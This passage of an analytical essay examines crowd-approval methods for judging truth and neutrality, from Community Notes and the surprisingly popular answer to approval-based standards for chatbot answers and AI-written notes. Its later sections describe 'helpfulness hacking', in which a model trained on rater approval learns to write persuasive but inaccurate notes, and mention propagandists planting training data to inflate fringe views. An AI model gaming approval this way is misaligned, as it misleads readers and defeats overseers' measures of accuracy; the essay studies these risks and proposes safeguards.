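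This protects members of a minority faction. If a rater regularly disagrees with the majority because of viewpoint, the viewpoint factor predicts the disagreement, so the residuals stay small and the rater keeps a high weight. Consensus-based auditing could reduce the same rater's influence.

It helps a lone dissenter much less. Suppose a rater judges ten notes correctly. The residual is 0.1 in size on eight of them. The other two are shared errors, for which the formula predicts a rating of 0.9 and the dissenter gives 0. The average squared residual is 0.17, which gives the dissenter a weight of about 6. Someone who went along with both errors and had residuals of 0.1 throughout would have a weight of 100, about 17 times as much.

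In tests on about a year of ratings from 2023 and 2024, the method predicted the next week's ratings better than the existing formula. The mean size of the errors fell by 5.7% and the median by 28%. The much smaller drop in the mean suggests that many of the largest errors remained.

A method that predicts ratings better doesn't necessarily select true notes better. A partisan who approves every note from one side is very easy to predict, and so is a group that consistently believes the same falsehood. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that their method gives the most precise estimate of a note's helpfulness among methods that reweight raters in this way, but only if raters report their honest judgments and their errors are random. A shared error violates the second condition because it pushes many ratings in the same direction. Alimohammadi and colleagues did not compare the selected notes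 with expert judgments of accuracy, and they leave open how raters would behave if being predictable gave them more influence.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A system can also look for informed minorities by asking people to predict what others will say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. It argues that ordinary vote counts favor "shallow, lowest common denominator information" over knowledge that few people have.

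One of their test questions was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 of 100 people say yes and expect 85% of the group to agree with them, while 35 say no and expect 75% of the group to say yes. (These numbers are invented.)

| Answer | Average prediction | Actual votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 81.5% | 65% |
| No | 18.5% | 35% |

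"No" gets almost twice as many votes as predicted, so the method selects it. The method works here because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital also know that Philadelphia is a common mistake, while people who make the mistake expect little disagreement.

The general argument compares two possible worlds. If Philadelphia were the capital, perhaps 95% of people would say yes. Since it isn't, 65% do. People who know both figures but aren't certain which world they live in will predict something in between, so the actual vote for "yes" falls below the predictions and the vote for "no" exceeds them. The correct answer must win more votes when it is true than when it is false, but it doesn't need a majority. According to MIT, the method made 22.2% fewer errors in tests than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident on average.

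The method fails if people are less likely to accept a claim when it is true. If people accept 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones, and predict acceptance rates between those figures, a true claim will be less popular than predicted. It also needs informed people in the group. The sailors and pilots who doubted the second Tonkin attack were not members of Congress, so asking senators to predict one another's votes would have revealed nothing about what had happened at sea.

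False beliefs can be surprisingly popular too. Suppose 10% of a group think the moon landing was faked and predict that 20% will say so, while the other 90% predict 3%. The average prediction is 4.7%, so "faked" is more popular than predicted and wins. The assumptions of Prelec and colleagues rule out this kind of misjudgment, but members of rival factions may easily misjudge how common a belief is on the other side. An organized group could also cheat by giving its preferred answer and predicting that almost nobody else will.

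The method needs no record of past votes, so it could be tried on a single disputed note. Raters would also have to say how they expect others to rate the note.

### Mill's argument for hearing dissent

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that even if everyone but one person agreed, the rest would have no right to silence that person. The dissenting opinion might be true, and anyone who suppresses it assumes they cannot be mistaken. It might also contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. Even if it is entirely false, answering it reminds people why they believe the accepted view, which otherwise becomes a dogma they repeat without understanding.

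Mill also thought that we can be confident in a belief only if everyone has had an open invitation to disprove it. Suppose that when a claim is false, there is a 60% chance that somebody knows and objects, and that when it is true, there is a 10% chance that somebody objects by mistake. Hearing no objection is then 2.25 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9 divided by 0.4). If objectors can't speak, there will be no objection either way, and this likelihood ratio falls to 1. In 1964, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, officials pressed Herrick to retract his doubts and told some intelligence analysts to keep theirs to themselves. The lack of objections in Congress was therefore very weak evidence that the attack had happened.

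Mill's argument doesn't require X to display every dissenting note. Contributors can still read a note that the public can't see, and its writer can post the same words as an ordinary reply. Consensus-based auditing is harder to reconcile with Mill's argument, because it can also take away a dissenter's influence over later notes. X could keep its strict rule for displaying notes but let consistent dissenters keep writing and rating them. It could also show contributors the best objection to a note before they rate it.

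## Cross-faction approval as a standard for AI answers

Some researchers also want to judge AI chatbots by cross-faction approval. X leaves a post without a note if the factions can't agree on one, but a chatbot can't always stay silent, because someone who asks it about gun control expects an answer. The standard therefore has to identify the best answer a model could give, even if neither side likes it much.

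### The case for asking both sides

In a 2024 experiment by Potter and colleagues, conversations with several language models moved people's voting intentions toward Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, although nobody had instructed the models to persuade them. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) uses this result to ask who should decide what a model says about politics.

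In July 2025 the White House required AI for government contracts to be "ideologically neutral." Several AI companies have built their own neutrality tests but keep their methods largely private. Stray doubts that any product designer could choose the right position on every issue in every country. Nagorno-Karabakh, for example, is a territory that both Armenia and Azerbaijan have claimed. When a researcher asked language models which country it belongs to, the answer depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

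Stray also rejects two simpler standards. A model trained never to change anyone's mind would have to hide good arguments from people who were wrong. Requiring every statement to be true isn't enough either, because a model can still mislead people by leaving out inconvenient facts. People on the side hurt by the omission would probably notice it, so Stray proposes asking them.

### Maximum equal approval

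Stray's standard, maximum equal approval, selects the answer with the highest level of approval shared by all sides. Raters judge whether the answer fairly represents their view, given that it may represent other views as well, rather than whether they agree with it or would have written it themselves. Wikipedia's editors similarly aim to describe a dispute so that all the main participants accept the description of their own position.

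Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn cross-faction approval into a formula. They first discard any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. The remaining answers form the Pareto frontier, on which one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls. From these they choose the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. Without the first step, the formula could choose an answer that both sides hate equally, because the gap would be zero.

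The standard is demanding for raters, who have to recognize a weak version of their own side's argument, notice when the other side's argument misleads, and approve a fair answer that they disagree with. They also have to rate sincerely. Suppose one answer has 68% approval on side A and 69% on side B, while another, which leans toward A, has 72% and 60%. The first answer wins because its gap is one point and the other's is 12. If A's members pretend to dislike the first answer and its approval on their side falls to 50%, its gap grows to 19 points and the answer that leans their way wins.

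Someone must also decide how to define the sides. According to X's documentation, as quoted by Andreou and Sirivianos, Community Notes keeps to a single line of disagreement "to avoid overfitting," or mistaking noise in the ratings for a real division. Stray and colleagues instead let the sides change with the issue. Their data supports this choice, since opinions on the death penalty and labor unions had little to do with whether someone was liberal or conservative on other subjects.

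For future systems, they suggest using justified representation to choose the sides, so that every large enough group of like-minded people is represented. Stray thinks three to five sides may be the practical limit, so a group would need 20% to 33% of the population to be guaranteed representation. The sides would be chosen by how many people hold a position, regardless of whether it is plausible. Propagandists could exploit this by planting enough text in a model's training data to make a fringe position look popular.

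No single party decides what the model says under this standard, but whoever defines the sides and recruits the raters still has considerable influence.

### A test on 20 US issues

Stray and colleagues tested the standard on 20 policy disputes, including abortion, gun control, and moving money from police departments to social services. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly worded on either side. They collected eight answers to each question, 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of models available in spring 2026. The other three came from GPT 5.4, which they told to argue for one side, argue for the other, or give each side a short paragraph and end by acknowledging the tradeoffs.

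The 7,434 American participants each saw one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had produced it. The researchers assigned people to sides by their stated position on the issue. The main results measure agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response," which is a little different from Stray's original question about fair representation. The researchers scored agreement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), so 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree." The table gives averages over all 20 issues.

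| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer was the maximum equal approval answer on 12 of the 20 issues. Each side's approval was only about 0.06 lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued its own case. The gap was much larger on some issues, with conservatives' approval 26% lower on abortion and liberals' 14% lower on police funding. One participant who disliked a balanced answer on school vouchers wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin."

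Four of the five default answers did better with liberals than with conservatives, GPT's by the widest margin. Grok's did almost equally well with both sides on average, but it swung widely toward liberals on abortion and toward conservatives on deportation. Both sides also liked it less than the balanced answer, and it reached the Pareto frontier on only one issue.

A score of 0.68 means that the average reply was a little short of "agree," not that 68% of people approved. "Maximum" here means the best of the eight kinds of answer tested, and a better one may exist. The 29,736 ratings were spread over 1,600 answers, so each answer had only about 19 raters from both sides combined. The averages for each issue are therefore much more reliable than the score of any single answer.

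The experiment shows that people who disagree about abortion can approve of the same answer about it, but not that the answer is accurate, because nobody checked the answers' factual claims. The finding that the defaults lean liberal is also about approval. If the evidence on some point favors one side, an accurate answer may well please that side more.

### Questions with a factual answer

Stray and colleagues propose their standard as a definition of neutrality and state that approval is not the same as truth. They chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and excluded questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

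The trouble starts when people apply the standard to a question of fact. In the homicide example, suppose the city's figures are correct, homicides fell by 5%, and someone asks a chatbot whether they rose. (The approval rates are invented.)

| Answer | Approval among people who wanted the police cut | Approval among people who opposed it |
|---|---|---|
| "No, homicides fell by 5%." | 95% | 40% |
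| "The city reports a 5% fall, but some residents dispute its figures." | 70% | 68% |

Maximum equal approval selects the second answer. Both halves of that answer are true, but if nobody has found anything wrong with the figures, it leaves the reader less certain than the evidence justifies. This can happen even when opponents are honest, because one who accepts the figures could still fairly say no when asked whether the first answer includes their perspective.

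Stray replies that if the people in a dispute value accuracy, the winning answer should also be among the most rigorous, since a side that spots missing evidence or a fallacy won't approve it. Stray and colleagues add that most real controversies mix facts with values, and that people often disagree about which sources to trust. They expect their standard to push models toward factual answers but call this a question for future work. They also cite a 2025 paper in which Martel and colleagues found that political motives can help crowds check facts.

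The reply assumes, like the argument for Community Notes, that the hostile camp responds to truth. If 85% of the cut's opponents approved the plain answer once they saw the figures, it would have higher approval than the hedged one on both sides and would win. But a hostile camp that ignores the evidence does more damage under maximum equal approval, because it can change what the answer says, while on Community Notes it can only keep a correction hidden.

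Stray discusses the shape of the earth as an extreme case. The default answer can simply call the earth round, because giving both sides whenever someone mentions the planet would be tiresome. Stray would include the best flat-earth arguments if the user believed them, or if an important policy debate depended on the question, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth would win. On this view, the standard doesn't apply to a fact that hardly anyone disputes, but a falsehood that 30% of the public believes would count as a side that the model has to represent fairly.

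### AI-written notes on X

Community Notes is a larger test of AI text that needs approval from both sides, this time on mostly factual claims. X has let AI writers propose notes since September 2025. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months. One model searched the web and X for evidence, and a second decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The table shows the average share of a note's ratings that were "helpful."

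| Raters' viewpoint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better than human notes with all three groups, though their lead was smallest on the right. The preference was much weaker when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. Of those comparisons, 71% were ties, the AI note won 15.8%, and the human note won 13.2%.

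X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the AI notes (13.1%) than of the human notes (18.0%). AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the two display rates were almost equal.

R Street Institute looked at all AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026 and found the reverse, with X displaying 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. It also divided the total number of ratings by the number of displayed notes. AI writers used 304 ratings for every note that X displayed, and human writers used 908. (These totals include ratings on failed notes and ratings that arrived after a note appeared, so a single note needs far fewer.)

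The choice of posts probably explains much of that difference. Human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time on the posts Li and Bakker's AI writer chose, about twice the human rate across the platform.

Neither study had experts check whether the notes were accurate. Li and Bakker's closest measure of accuracy is a tag that raters can use to mark a note as incorrect. Among raters who gave a note less than full marks, 24.0% used the tag for AI notes and 22.6% for human notes, a difference that could easily be chance. AI notes got full marks more often, so a somewhat smaller share of all their raters probably thought they were wrong.

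The AI notes' clearer advantages were in sourcing and tone, as in R Street's data. They cited news outlets rated higher for factual reporting, which is some evidence of accuracy, but a note can misreport a good source. Raters again found many AI notes unnecessary, and R Street describes some that were factually correct but written as if a joke post were serious.

Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Crowd*, tried to separate accuracy from approval. They took 1,268 health notes, half of which raters had found helpful and half not helpful, and used AI to check in turn whether each note's evidence was relevant, whether the note reported that evidence correctly, and whether the note was helpful. Only 73.2% of the notes that raters had called helpful passed all three checks. Wu and colleagues conclude that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

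The 27% of helpful notes that failed were not necessarily all false. A note could fail because its evidence was irrelevant, or because the last check disagreed with the raters about helpfulness. A note could also pass by accurately repeating a source that was wrong. Notes by AI models did better than human notes on correctness in this test, but the judge was also an AI model.

### Approval as a training reward

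So far, approval has only been a way to choose among finished answers. Developers can also train a model to produce text that wins approval. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, a paper whose authors include several people who run Community Notes at X, propose a method called reinforcement learning from community feedback:

1. Train a second model on past ratings to predict how different types of raters would rate a new note.
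2. Combine the predicted ratings into an expected note intercept.
3. Use that intercept as the reward, so that the writing model learns to produce notes that score higher.

Stray similarly suggests training a chatbot on each side's predicted approval, because asking real people about every possible answer would be far too slow.

Li and colleagues warn that this could lead to "helpfulness hacking," where a model learns to write notes that sound neutral and persuade raters but are inaccurate. They expect the risk to grow as models get better at assembling impressive evidence for almost any claim. They also fear that maximizing the score alone would produce bland notes, and suggest rewarding novelty as well.

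In the earlier example with two invented camps, reward can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a model writes 2,000 notes, half of them true, and training teaches it a style that the hostile camp accepts more readily. That camp's acceptance rate rises from 40% to 55% for true notes and from 5% to 20% for false ones, while the friendly camp's stays at 90% for true notes and 70% for false ones.

| | True notes approved | False notes approved | Precision |
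|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 360 | 35 | 91% |
| After training | 495 | 140 | 78% |

After training, the number of approved notes rises by 61% and coverage improves, but four times as many false notes are approved, even though the model writes no more of them than before. The training has weakened the link between approval and truth that made approval worth measuring. A developer who looked only at approval would miss this and consider the training a great success.

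Training on approval can improve accuracy if raters check the evidence, because a model then gains most by getting its facts right. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on what raises the score. It studies Collaborative Notes, a feature in which an AI model drafts a note and revises it after raters comment. Across 285 revisions, adopting a challenge to the draft's main claim was associated with a rise of about 0.085 in the note intercept, the measure of cross-faction approval, and adopting a suggestion about wording or format with a rise of 0.081. Whether the suggestions came with evidence that others could verify made no significant difference.

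The sample is small, and the comparison can't show that the suggestions caused the gains. Still, if editing raises the intercept about as much as correcting the substance does, training a model on the intercept would do little to make it produce corrections rather than edits.

X already uses approval in training. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* describes the company's main AI writer, which produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes in June 2026. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok that X trained further on data about what people had found helpful. Approval guides most of the other steps as well:

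- A model predicts which posts are likely to get an approved note.
- Another model picks the most promising of up to three drafts from each writing model.
- Filters reject drafts that look unlikely to win approval, partly by comparing them with 200 recent successes and failures.
- A further model watches the ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

X also lets successful AI writers submit more notes. The daily limit depends on a writer's approved notes minus its rejected ones, as a share of its notes that have enough ratings. A writer that reaches 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that reaches 20% can submit 500. X's team evaluates its own writer by how many notes win approval, how quickly they appear and how many ratings they use. These results would be just as good if the system had become better at persuading raters but no more accurate.

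Rewarding a model for approval also passes on any error the raters share, so the model can get a higher reward for repeating a censor's figures than for correcting them.

### Ways to limit the risk

As their main safeguard, Li and colleagues propose that people, not AI models, rate every note before the public sees it. Raters can then reject a note that the prediction model wrongly expected them to like, but this gives much less protection against false notes that people do like. Raters' attention is also scarce. De and colleagues found that collaborative notes had a median of five raters, and that only 1.8% won approval, compared with 14.1% of other AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

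AI tools could help raters look past the style of a note. Li and colleagues suggest having one model attack the note, looking for misquoted sources and counterevidence, while another defends it. The rater then judges specific objections instead of starting from nothing. Li and colleagues admit that these tools may make the same mistakes as the note writers.

The source checks already in use vary in how much they test. Before an AI writer can publish on X, 95% of the links in its trial notes must work, which shows only that the pages exist. X's own AI writer has a stricter filter for posts with pictures or video, which compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note claims that a picture is old, the source has to contain the same picture. This filter could catch a false claim that everyone found convincing, because it doesn't depend on what raters like.

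A separate accuracy check could do the same for other claims. Collaborative Notes uses AI to estimate each draft's accuracy, and drafts that score too low never reach raters. In the example above, suppose a check catches 80% of the approved false notes and wrongly blocks 10% of the true ones. About 446 true notes and 28 false ones remain, and precision rises from 78% to 94%. If the false notes that mislead raters also tend to pass the check, it might catch only 30% of them, and precision would reach just 82%.

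Developers could also include the check in the reward, but the model might then learn to satisfy the check without becoming more accurate. They should therefore keep at least one test out of training. For example, experts could regularly review a random sample of approved notes or chatbot answers.

Somebody has to choose those experts, but an audit would give the experts much less power than a veto, because an audit measures how often the system is right without deciding any single answer. Each side could nominate some of the experts. On a question such as whether abortion should be legal, the experts could check the facts in a balanced answer, but they would have no expert basis for saying which side should win.
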